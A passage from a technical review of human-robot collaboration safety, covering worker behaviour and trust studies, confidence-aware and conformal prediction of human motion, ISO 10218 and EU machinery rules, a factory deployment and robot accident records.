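If a participant ignored the machine more than 11 times, it drove into them unless they dodged. A truck could also hit them after about 15 minutes. In the first session, 24 of the 32 participants had a simulated accident. A week later, they looked round on 70% of the machine's approaches, compared with 38% the first time (effect size 1.22). Among the eight who had avoided an accident, the rate rose from 71% to 78%, which was not significant.

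The comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect. Ignoring the machine was the main trigger for an accident, so the 24 were largely people with poor first scores, and a group selected for poor scores tends to do better the second time whatever happens in between. Ten of the 24 had another accident in the second session. EHS Today's *Can AI and VR Help Avoid Construction Accidents* reports that, in later work, road crews spent more time looking towards approaching traffic after virtual-reality training, which suggests that at least some of the effect carries over to real roads.

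### Trust after a robot's mistake

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, asked 30 students to build a wall of foam bricks with a four-legged robot that fetched the bricks. The students rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100 after each event. Average trust was 65.3 before they worked with the robot, 76.5 after a successful delivery and 57.0 after a scripted failure. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. When the robot's job was to count bricks instead of fetching them, the apology recovered 38% of the loss.

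Every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of a short pause and a second questionnaire. Ratings of the robot as friendly and communicative recovered strongly after the failed delivery, even though participants had no new evidence that it worked. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly.

Trust rose and fell most sharply among the 12 participants aged 18 to 24. The trust they regained soon faded, while the eight participants aged 25 to 30 kept theirs. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology. These groups are too small to support general conclusions about age or attitude, but they show that an average trust curve can match the responses of few participants.

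None of this establishes where people will stand or reach. Miller and colleagues measured trust and distance and found no significant relationship between them on either approach (r = 0.01 and 0.17). With only 28 people, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

The experiments are also short. Naderi and colleagues' sessions lasted up to two hours, and those in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) averaged about 30 minutes. Such experiments can measure the effect of one failure, but not of a failure that recurs every week for a year.

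### Tired workers and recovering patients

A few researchers have recorded something closer to a working day. In *Manual assembly and Human–Robot Collaboration in repetitive assembly processes*, Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) had 12 people assemble tile cutters for four hours by hand and four hours with a collaborative arm. After two hours, people felt less in control with the robot than without it. By the end of the session the difference was no longer statistically significant, although 12 people are too few to conclude that it had disappeared.

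The same group then ran a full eight-hour shift with six people aged 20 or 21, as Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2025) report in *Eye-tracking support for analyzing human factors in human-robot collaboration*. Each made about 120 tile cutters. Eye-tracking data were usable for only four people. The researchers standardised each person's readings against that person's own average, because pupil size and eye movements vary so much between people that raw readings would be hard to compare.

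Pupils were widest at the start of the morning, when the workers were learning the task, and at the start of the afternoon, when they were tired and had to return to it. A robot that monitored only pupil size could mistake a tired worker for a beginner. The average time the eyes rested on one spot distinguished the two states better because it rose sharply after lunch.

Neither experiment measured whether tired people moved differently near the arm, but research on other monotonous jobs gives some reason to worry about attention. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% in half an hour.

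There is even less evidence on patients. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that a robot sharing control with someone has to judge what the person can do and how tired they are at that moment, but experiments that follow a patient's ability through months of treatment with a robot are hard to find. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* recommends about 20 minutes of familiarisation, preferably the day before a study, because some participants' speech took a day to return to normal. In *Effectiveness of Social Behaviors for Autonomous Wheelchair Robot to Support Elderly People*, participants rode a robotic wheelchair only a few times. The researchers expected that people's preferred speed would change with longer use and that the chair would have to relearn it.

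Engineers therefore have good reason to think that people change, but little basis for predicting how much a particular person will have changed by a given date. One response is to let the robot update its model of the person as it works.

### Lowering confidence when a prediction fails

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of a person who usually, but not always, does the sensible thing. Each possible action u has a value Q(u). For someone walking to a door, the value is higher the more directly the step leads there. The probability of an action is

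P(u) = exp(β Q(u)) / Σ exp(β Q(u′))

where the sum runs over all the actions in the model. The number β controls how strongly the person favours high-value actions. Suppose the worker at the screwdriving table can reach for the next housing, which has a value of 0, or for a tray or a box of screws, which each have a value of −1.

| β | Next housing | Tray | Box of screws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
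| 0.29 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2.9 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Psychologists read β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. A worker who reaches for the tray may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

The robot doesn't know β, so it keeps a probability for each of several values and updates them by Bayes' rule after every action. Suppose it starts with equal belief in high confidence (β = 2.9) and low confidence (β = 0.29), and the worker reaches for the tray. That action had a probability of 0.05 under high confidence and 0.30 under low, so the new probability of low confidence is

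(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86.

The prediction for the next reach therefore spreads out. The chance that the worker goes for the housing falls from 65% to 47%, and the chance for each of the other places rises from 17.5% to 26%. If the robot must avoid every place the hand might enter with more than some small probability, the region it has to avoid is now larger.

A long record of ordinary behaviour can make this rule dangerously slow. Each reach for the housing multiplies the odds of high confidence by 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. After 20 in a row, the worker would have to make ten unexpected reaches before low confidence became the more likely explanation. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift part of the way back to equal odds before each update, so that old observations count for less. If the robot gave the original equal belief a 10% weight before each update,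 one unexpected reach after a long ordinary spell would raise the probability of low confidence to 36%, and a second would raise it to 78%.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, a small flying robot with four rotors. They compared this adaptive robot with robots whose confidence was always high or always low. When people walked straight to a goal the robots knew about, all three did about equally well. When people stepped round a coffee spill the robots did not know about, the adaptive robot usually kept further from them and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal the robots did not know about, it stayed about as far from them as the other robots did and was several seconds faster.

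The resulting safety certificate can understate the risk of a collision. The planner rejects a path if the chance of collision at any moment exceeds 1%, and it uses the highest of these chances as its estimate for the whole path. If a path had ten moments that each carried an independent 1% risk, the true chance of a collision would be 9.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning compensates for it.

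Low confidence also does not let the model predict actions missing from its list. At β = 0 the model treats every listed action as equally likely, but if it lists only walking, its predictions still won't cover someone who starts running.

### Updating a reachable set on the road

Recomputing a person's reachable set each time confidence changes can take too long for a moving car. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do most of the computation beforehand by training a neural network on a family of reachable sets, one for each range of steering and acceleration that another driver might use. On the road, the car estimates its confidence in its prediction of the other driver, widens or narrows the range, and looks up the matching set in about 4 milliseconds.

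They tried this on two recorded traffic scenes. In one, a driver began a U-turn from the wrong lane while the robot car was approaching at 21 m/s. The prediction software had predicted that the other car would stay put or creep forward. When the turn contradicted this, the confidence estimate fell and the reachable set grew. The robot car began to brake 52 m before the stop line and stopped in time. Without the confidence estimate, it detected the danger only 10 m before the line and crashed, because it needed 22 m to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s². The result was similar in the other scene, where a driver ran a stop sign.

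Nakamura and Bansal picked both scenes because they expected the prediction software to fail on them, and they tuned the lowest confidence level by hand until the car was safe in both. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail in ordinary traffic or how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

The sets are also much smaller than the worst-case sets behind SARA shield. For each control, the researchers kept only the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution, to match the size of an earlier method's regions. At the lowest confidence, the range is almost six times as wide, but for a normal distribution it still covers only about 41% of the original prediction. The set includes more of the driver's likely positions than these percentages suggest, because it allows the driver to hold the most extreme steering in the range for three seconds. A driver who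 swerves harder than that can still leave the set.

### Adjusting the error rate after each miss

Confidence updates need a model of what the person wants. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs only a record of hits and misses. Like the method for the joystick-controlled assistive arm, it widens the region after a miss and narrows it after a success, so new movements need not resemble the old ones. It does this by changing the permitted miss rate α after every movement:

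new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the hand left its region and 0 if it stayed inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers α by 0.018 and a success raises it by 0.002, so it takes nine successes to undo one miss.

In the earlier example, 19 errors gave a 17 cm ball for the worker's hand. After one miss, α falls from 0.100 to 0.082, and the radius grows from the 18th smallest error to the 19th, which is 25 cm. After three misses in a row, α is 0.046, and 19 errors are too few to give a finite ball, so the arm has to stop or fall back on the worker's top speed.

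With these settings, the long-run guarantee is that the observed miss rate after T movements is within 46/T of 10%, however the person behaves, provided that the region becomes unlimited whenever α reaches zero. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 4,600 movements, or almost five eight-hour shifts at one reach every 30 seconds. A larger step would reduce the number of movements needed but make the region jump more after each miss.

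The guarantee covers the miss rate over many movements, not the next movement in particular. Suppose that every tenth reach is a lunge for a dropped screw and ends 20 cm from where the program predicted. The first lunge falls outside the 17 cm ball and counts as a miss. The ball then grows to 25 cm for the nine ordinary reaches that follow, although 17 cm would have been enough, and shrinks back to 17 cm before the next lunge. The method misses every lunge while keeping its miss rate at exactly the promised 10%.

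Real lunges don't follow such a schedule, but they are rare and sudden, and a rule that reacts to the last miss handles gradual change much better. It would work well for a worker whose reaches become slightly less predictable with each hour of a shift.

### When the robot changes the person

Both kinds of update follow the person's behaviour, but the robot also partly causes that behaviour. In Gervasi and colleagues' four-hour sessions, the 12 assemblers made 928 tile cutters by hand and 705 with the robot, which held parts for them and set much of the pace. A program trained on the manual sessions would have learned the wrong timing for the robot sessions, even though the people and the product were the same.

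People may not notice such an influence. In *More than just co-workers*, working beside a humanoid robot changed people's performance, and their questionnaire answers suggested they were unaware of it. The effect was larger in people with more experience of robots (r = 0.44 among 22 participants). If that holds elsewhere, recordings of novices will show less influence than a robot has on its regular co-workers, and asking those co-workers will not reveal the difference.

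People may also learn to stop watching a very safe robot. The students with the virtual broom said afterwards that they had stopped looking round because the vehicles were moving normally and seemed to pose no threat. They were right for most of the session, since the sweeping machine turned back every time. People who work beside an arm with speed and separation monitoring have the same experience hundreds of times a shift. Their inattention matters little while the arm keeps its distance, but it becomes dangerous when the factory installs a controller that relies on people keeping out of the way, or moves the worker to an older machine that doesn't stop.

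A robot and a worker who adapt to each other can also gradually end up working closer together. Suppose a robot sets its stopping distance each week at 90% of the closest distance the worker kept the week before, and the worker, finding that nothing bad happens, moves in to match. A distance of 1.2 m would shrink to 0.42 m in ten weeks without any single week's change looking alarming.

Researchers can simulate such loops, but the outcome may depend heavily on one assumption. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) models a warehouse worker who tires and a robot that offers help. In the first version, trust rose only if the worker's effort matched the robot's. The simulated worker saved energy, which counted as a failed interaction, and trust collapsed completely. The researchers then redefined success as any help that reduced the worker's fatigue, and trust settled at a high level. No people took part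 in either version, so the simulation cannot show which definition is closer to the truth.

The tests of confidence-aware prediction leave out the feedback between the person and the robot. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot, and both their simulations and Nakamura and Bansal's used recordings of people. A recorded pedestrian cannot step aside for a quadcopter or grow used to it. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person who steps aside only makes the robot safer, but this does not cover someone who has learned that the robot always gives way and so walks straight at it.

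To measure how a new controller affects workers' behaviour, researchers would have to record the same workers before and after the change, for long enough that the novelty wears off. Until someone has done this, a bound on how fast people can physically move is the safer basis for the first weeks with a new controller, because it does not depend on how they behaved with the old one.

### Should the robot have a model of each person?

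The main argument for personal models is the evidence that people differ. One warning signal is unlikely to suit both the students who looked round at most approaches and the four who never did. The eye-tracking data showed that signs of fatigue mean little without the person's own baseline. Rehabilitation robots need some personalisation because they have to respond to each patient's need for support. Fisac and colleagues' method can personalise its model by updating β together with other features of the person, such as whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive.

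It is hard to decide what to measure and what the measurement should be allowed to change. *Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* describes a robot that helps workers take apart electronic waste. A camera system recognises the worker and looks up a trust score, and the safety distance is shorter for workers with high trust in the robot. If a worker comes closer than this shorter distance, the robot returns to its starting position and stops.

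This may make the robot more pleasant to work with, but trust is a poor basis for a safety distance. A robot arm needs the same distance to stop whether or not the worker trusts it. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, trust did not predict the distance people preferred, and in Naderi and colleagues' experiment, trust changed by about 20 points after a single failure. A worker who trusts the robot completely may also have stopped watching it, which would be a reason for a longer distance.

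Lack of data is a more general problem. Calibrating a model on one worker's reaches can take many shifts, and designers also have to choose how much past data it should use. A model that uses only the last shift can track a worker who is changing, but its data will include few or no rare movements. Using the last 100 shifts would include more of them, but the model would then average across half a year, during which the worker has probably changed.

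Personal models also need personal information. The experiments on fatigue used glasses that recorded where people looked for eight hours and wristbands that measured heartbeat and sweating. Workers may not want a manager to see that a system has detected tiredness or a new tremor, and those who fear this might decline to take part. Workers with a medical condition have the most reason to decline, although they would perhaps benefit most from a model that fits them.

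In a shared workplace, the robot must also identify who is there. When two people are within reach, it has to use the larger of their two distances, which removes much of the benefit. It can also mistake one worker for another. If this happened in one approach out of 1,000, there would be a 26% chance of at least one mix-up in a shift of 300 approaches, and some mix-ups would give a fast-moving worker the distance meant for a slow one.

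The most serious objection to updating the model is that the robot may come to treat carelessness as normal. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when a worker looks towards the arm at least ten percentage points less often than in the previous week. A worker who looks 70% of the time at first, and five points less each week, would be down to 30% after eight weeks without setting it off. Comparing each week with the first would catch the decline, but would also raise alarms about a worker who looks less because they have learned where the arm goes.

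If a worker has begun to lean carelessly across the table, a robot that has learned to expect this can keep clear, and is safer than one that hasn't. The same data become harmful if they lead the robot to relax a limit because the worker has leaned in 500 times without being hurt.

Designers can keep the two uses apart by letting personal data make the robot more cautious immediately, but never less cautious than a fixed limit. At the screwdriving table, if the sensors saw a worker reach at 2.0 m/s, the robot would use a stopping distance of 1.4 m instead of 1.2 m for that worker from then on. No record of calm behaviour, however long, would bring the distance below 1.2 m. However, the arm could never work closer to a careful person than the fixed limit allows, and working closer to careful people is much of the reason a factory would want personal models.

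## Robots in use: certification rules, factory deployments and accident records

Before a robot arm can start work at a real screwdriving table, the installer has to show that the installation meets current safety rules. Those rules contain little about predicting or adapting to people. They set fixed limits and restrict who may be near the robot, but leave the installer to work out how people might misuse it.

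### Rules for the whole application

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts. The first covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and spelled out requirements for safety functions that the 2011 edition had only implied.

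The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066 and dropped the term "collaborative robot", because in ISO's view only an application can be collaborative. An arm might be safe beside a worker while it moves foam blocks and unsafe once it holds a screwdriver, so the installer has to assess the arm together with its tool and its task. The standard has requirements for speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which the worker steers the arm directly. It also covers assessing possible contacts between people and moving parts, and checking the safety settings and contact limits.

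The robot standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on safeguard distances. Under the robot standard's own rules, only the edition it cites applies, which excludes the 2024 edition and its new distances for systems that track people. The robot standard does have its own annex on separation distance.

The standard applies only where access is limited to working adults, which reduces the variation between people by excluding children, shoppers and patients. Those workers can still be 19 or 66, hard of hearing, or in their first week. They can also be pregnant or taking painkillers, and the Mainz pain study used to set the pressure limits excluded both groups.

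Installers deal with the remaining variation through a risk assessment under ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery. They define who will use the machine and how, list the hazards, and estimate each risk. If a risk is too high, they first try to change the design, then add guards or sensors, and rely on warnings and training only for what is left. The assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the designer did not intend but could readily have predicted from how people behave.

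This amounts to a model of human behaviour in ordinary English. At the table, it would include a worker who straightens a housing after pressing the start button, and perhaps one who tapes the button down. The robot standard covers only misuse that the installer can reasonably foresee, so the model depends on the installer's experience. A model checker could go through every way of skipping or repeating a step, but someone would still have to judge which are foreseeable.

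### What a performance level covers

The function that stops the arm when someone comes too close also has to be reliable. ISO 13849-1, which the robot standard cites, grades such functions in five performance levels by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D).

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
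| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

An assessor can determine the required level for a safety function by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm. If the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, the function needs level d when people have a realistic chance of avoiding the harm, and level e when they have almost no chance. One annex of the 2025 standard sets performance requirements for safety functions, and another gives an example of how to determine a level.

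A worker who sees and hears well might step back from an arm that fails to stop, while a colleague with stiff hips might not. The method gives one level for the function, so the assessor has to decide which worker to assume, and the choice can change the permitted failure rate tenfold.

A performance level also covers only failures of the machine. If the stop function at the table just reaches level d, with one dangerous failure per million hours, the chance of such a failure in an eight-hour shift is 8 in a million. In the earlier example, where one approach in 200 was faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s, a worker exceeded that speed at least once in 78% of shifts. In those shifts, the arm could still be moving when the worker reached it, even if every component worked perfectly.

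### European law and robots outside factories

In the European Union (EU), the law sets the requirements for machines, and manufacturers can use harmonised standards to show that a machine meets them. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires manufacturers to allow for variation in operators' size, strength and stamina, but it gives no figures.

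Machinery safety functions that use AI were due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, but an amending regulation took machinery out of those rules. The amendment received final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission now has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

The trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the gap this leaves in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the general safety requirements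 still apply in full. No harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation deals with AI yet, so manufacturers may meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani, however, argue in effect that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

The regulation also requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to keep to a defined task and movement space. A robot that relearned a worker's reaching movements every week would probably count as such a system. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports that industry representatives asked for a postponement because many of the standards they needed would not be ready in time.

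Robots for dressing and rehabilitation fall outside ISO 10218-2, which excludes healthcare, aids for disabled people and service robots that the public can approach. ISO published a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014.

It is less clear how the standards apply to humanoids. The 2025 standard counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot but does not cover hazards from the platform's movement. If a factory humanoid is treated the same way, the standard would cover what it does with its arms but not how it walks or falls. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. Even an emergency stop is a problem for these robots, because a two-legged machine that loses power may fall on someone. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies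 and concluded that standards are lagging behind the technology.

### A learning-based robot on a motor line

A robot can work beside people in a factory even if its safety system is not certified. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes how engineers at Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor line in the company's plant. One arm inserted cables into the motors and the other soldered them. The robot worked without a fence and produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, while a worker came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts or collect motors.

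Ten times a second, a neural network uses readings from a laser scanner in one corner of the space to estimate which 5 cm cubes contain an obstacle. If obstacles fill more than 0.1% of the working area, the robot stops. If they are only in the surrounding zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, it slows to 70% of its normal speed.

The engineers trained the network on simulated boxes of random size and movement, plus less than eight minutes of real recordings with nobody present. Because the training data included no people, the network doesn't depend on any theory of how workers behave, but the engineers give no figure for how often it misses a worker.

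To check the slower speed, they calculated the kinetic energy at the end of each arm and compared it with SARA shield's limits for blunt contact. The peak was 0.295 J for the right arm and 0.167 J for the left. The table shows the right arm's energy as a share of each limit. The last column scales it up to normal speed, given that kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

| Part of the body | Limit | At 70% of normal speed | At normal speed |
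|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 123% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 46% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% | 40% |
| Torso | 1.60 J | 18% | 38% |
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 547% |

The hand is within its limit only if the robot has already slowed down. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s crosses a 0.3 m zone in 0.15 s. The scanner can take only one or two readings in that time, and the arm may have barely begun to slow.

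The engineers left the head out of the scenarios they evaluated because the ends of the arms stay between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below average head height. But a seated worker's face can be that low, and so can the face of someone who bends down to look at a solder joint. To respect the limit for the face, the robot would have to slow to

70% × √(0.11 / 0.295) = 42.7%

of its normal speed, which the engineers round to 43%. They note that this would need only a change to a setting. They do not estimate how much production it would cost.

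Treating both tools as blunt is also lenient, since one is a soldering iron. The right arm would exceed SARA shield's sharp-edge limits for a clamped hand, and even for a chest that is free to move. An energy limit also does not protect against burns, for which ISO 10218-2 refers to a separate standard on hot surfaces.

The engineers measured production directly, including the number of motors, the time taken for each and the quality of the joints. They did not measure any contact with a person or an instrument, so the energy figures are entirely calculated. To estimate how much the safety system slowed production, they replayed recordings made while ten motors were produced. Compared with a robot that ignored people, their monitor increased production time by 9%, while a rule that stopped the robot for anything within 0.2 m of the table increased it by 23%. As in the other replay experiments,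 the recorded workers could not respond to the robot's new behaviour, which weakens the estimate.

The engineers call the monitor a research prototype and say that certification would need more rigorous validation. Five hours without a reported collision is far too little evidence. It would take about three million hours of failure-free operation to show with 95% confidence, and with no other evidence, that a system has less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

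The robot had to make three unplanned pauses during the run. Two happened because the operator had forgotten to load cables, which the system could not detect. The third happened because solder jammed in the feeder and someone had to clear it. Many of the people killed by robots were doing this kind of work.

### Deaths and injuries on record

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. At least 24 people died during maintenance, including 12 who were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

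*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. The automated inventory system had a fault, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the power if he had opened it. He accidentally activated the robot's arm, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it.

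Three years later, an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him. He had finished a week's training in robotics three weeks earlier. Layne also describes later cases in which one worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle, and another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted.

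Injury records are larger but less detailed. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mostly amputated fingers or fractured bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly broke legs and feet. The head injuries are a reason to be cautious about leaving the head out of a contact analysis, although the robots in these accidents may have been much heavier and faster than Neuromeka's.

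The study also calls for sensors that can detect individual hands and feet. Neuromeka's monitor reacts when obstacles fill 0.1% of a zone. In a 2 m³ zone, that would be 16 of the 5 cm cubes, and a hand reaching in only to the wrist might fill fewer.

The largest collection of accident records comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved no more than a week off work. An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 301 cases and caught or compressed the worker in 144, and the worker struck the object in another 165. Another 222 claims were for overexertion or similar strain, such as hurting one's back while loading a robot, and 114 were for falls, slips and trips.

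Temporary factory staff made 98 of the claims. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack safety training and do not know the workplace well. The robot standard covers them because they are working adults, but a model of behaviour calibrated on a factory's regular staff might not.

### Accidents that the human models leave out

Several of these circumstances contradict assumptions in the proofs and experiments of earlier sections.

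| Circumstance | Example | Assumption it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| The worker enters while the robot has power | Operator clearing scrap, 1984 | People stay where the model places them |
| The worker bypasses a guard | Kenji Urada, 1981 | People use the guard as intended |
| The machine restarts | Worker removing debris from a forklift | A robot at rest is safe |
| The worker moves into an object | 165 claims in Ohio | Only the robot's energy matters in a contact |
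| The worker trips or falls | 114 claims in Ohio | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 or 2.0 m/s |

The last two rows need careful interpretation because many of the claims may not have involved a moving arm. A worker who trips over a cable beside a stationary robot is counted together with one who falls into the path of a moving arm.

The first three rows are a more serious problem for formal methods. SARA shield's tests used people doing assembly tasks at a table. The model of the worker at the screwdriving table had four steps, and none of them was a repair. A shield that stayed on and could detect the whole body might well protect someone clearing a jam. But maintenance staff may switch the robot to another mode or stand outside the cameras' view, and then neither the sensor data nor the human model is reliable.

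The robot standard deals with this work more directly than the proofs do. It covers maintenance and repair as well as normal operation, and has provisions on unexpected restarts, people being trapped inside the guarded area and the overriding of protective devices. After so many deaths during maintenance, an installer could hardly argue that a worker reaching in to clear a jam was unforeseeable. Designers could add these actions to formal models too. For the screwdriving task, they would include a jam that the worker sometimes clears without cutting the power, then check every point at which the arm could restart.

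### Limits of the records

Accident records are much better at revealing missing behaviours than at measuring risk. None of these three studies has data on how many people worked near robots or for how long. The yearly number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have helped. The rate per worker would have fallen by about 76% if the number of workers near robots doubled in that time, but would hardly have changed if that number halved.

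The counts are also too low. Layne found cases by searching short descriptions for words such as "robot", and would have missed those that used other words. The Ohio data leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and workers who do not claim because they fear retaliation. The severe-injury study relies on reports to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Employers have to report only amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that require a hospital stay. The study also leaves out states that run their own schemes, including Michigan, which together with Ohio had the most robot deaths in Layne's count.

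The accident records cover uncaged robots as well as caged ones. Layne thinks that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. In Ohio, 14% of claims mentioned a caged robot and 31% an uncaged one, while the other 55% did not contain enough information to tell. Suresh and colleagues class 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they use the word broadly, for applications such as assembly, welding and handling materials. That figure is therefore not the share of robots that were modern arms with force limits, and the claims begin 15 years before ISO/TS 15066 existed.

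Accident descriptions rarely include the quantities in a proof's formulas, which is their main gap for anyone checking the proof. A typical Ohio claim describes the accident in one to three sentences. It might record that an arm struck a welder's hand, but not how fast the hand was moving, how far away the arm was when it began to brake or how hard it hit. Even thousands of such claims would not be enough to judge whether 1.6 m/s is a reasonable limit.

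The records also leave out the injuries that robots prevent. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports on research into American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Robots often take over the most dangerous jobs, which could explain much of the decrease. The result is a reason to avoid rules so strict that factories keep people in those jobs, but it does not show that working beside a robot is safe.

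### Which evidence should count

People who study or build these systems disagree about how far certification should move beyond fixed limits. For traditional robots, Layne recommends guarded cells, a complete power shutdown and lockout, which means locking the power off so that nobody can restart the machine during a repair. These measures protect careful and careless workers equally well, provided that both use them. An inspector can check them without statistics. The same is true of a contact limit, which an inspector can test with a force gauge.

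Neuromeka's engineers first tried a simpler distance-based system but abandoned it because it raised too many false alarms in their cluttered workspace. Excessive caution can be a safety problem as well as an economic one, because it tempts workers to bypass the sensor, and the accident records show that people do bypass guards. Suresh and colleagues want standards for particular sectors and applications instead of universal ones, which would at least allow different limits for a motor line and a hospital.

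Thumm and colleagues take the probabilistic approach and calculate a PFH_D for their camera-based system. There is some logic to this, since the rules already accept a small probability of failure in brakes and sensors. But the evidence behind the two kinds of probability is very different. A manufacturer can test thousands of identical relays, which behave the same whoever is nearby, whereas the camera system's figure depends on how one test subject moved. An assessor could reasonably ask for data from many more people, including some who resemble the actual workforce, and for new measurements after the robot has been in use for a while.

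Formal proofs have a different advantage, which is that an assumption about people can be changed without redoing the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values in their rules for cars, and a similar arrangement could work for robot arms. At the screwdriving table, the manufacturer would prove once that the arm stops in time for any worker moving below a stated speed, and each factory would have to justify the speed for its own staff. An assessor who thought 1.6 m/s too low for a site where people hurry could require 2.0 m/s, and the factory would increase the stopping distance from 1.2 to 1.4 m.
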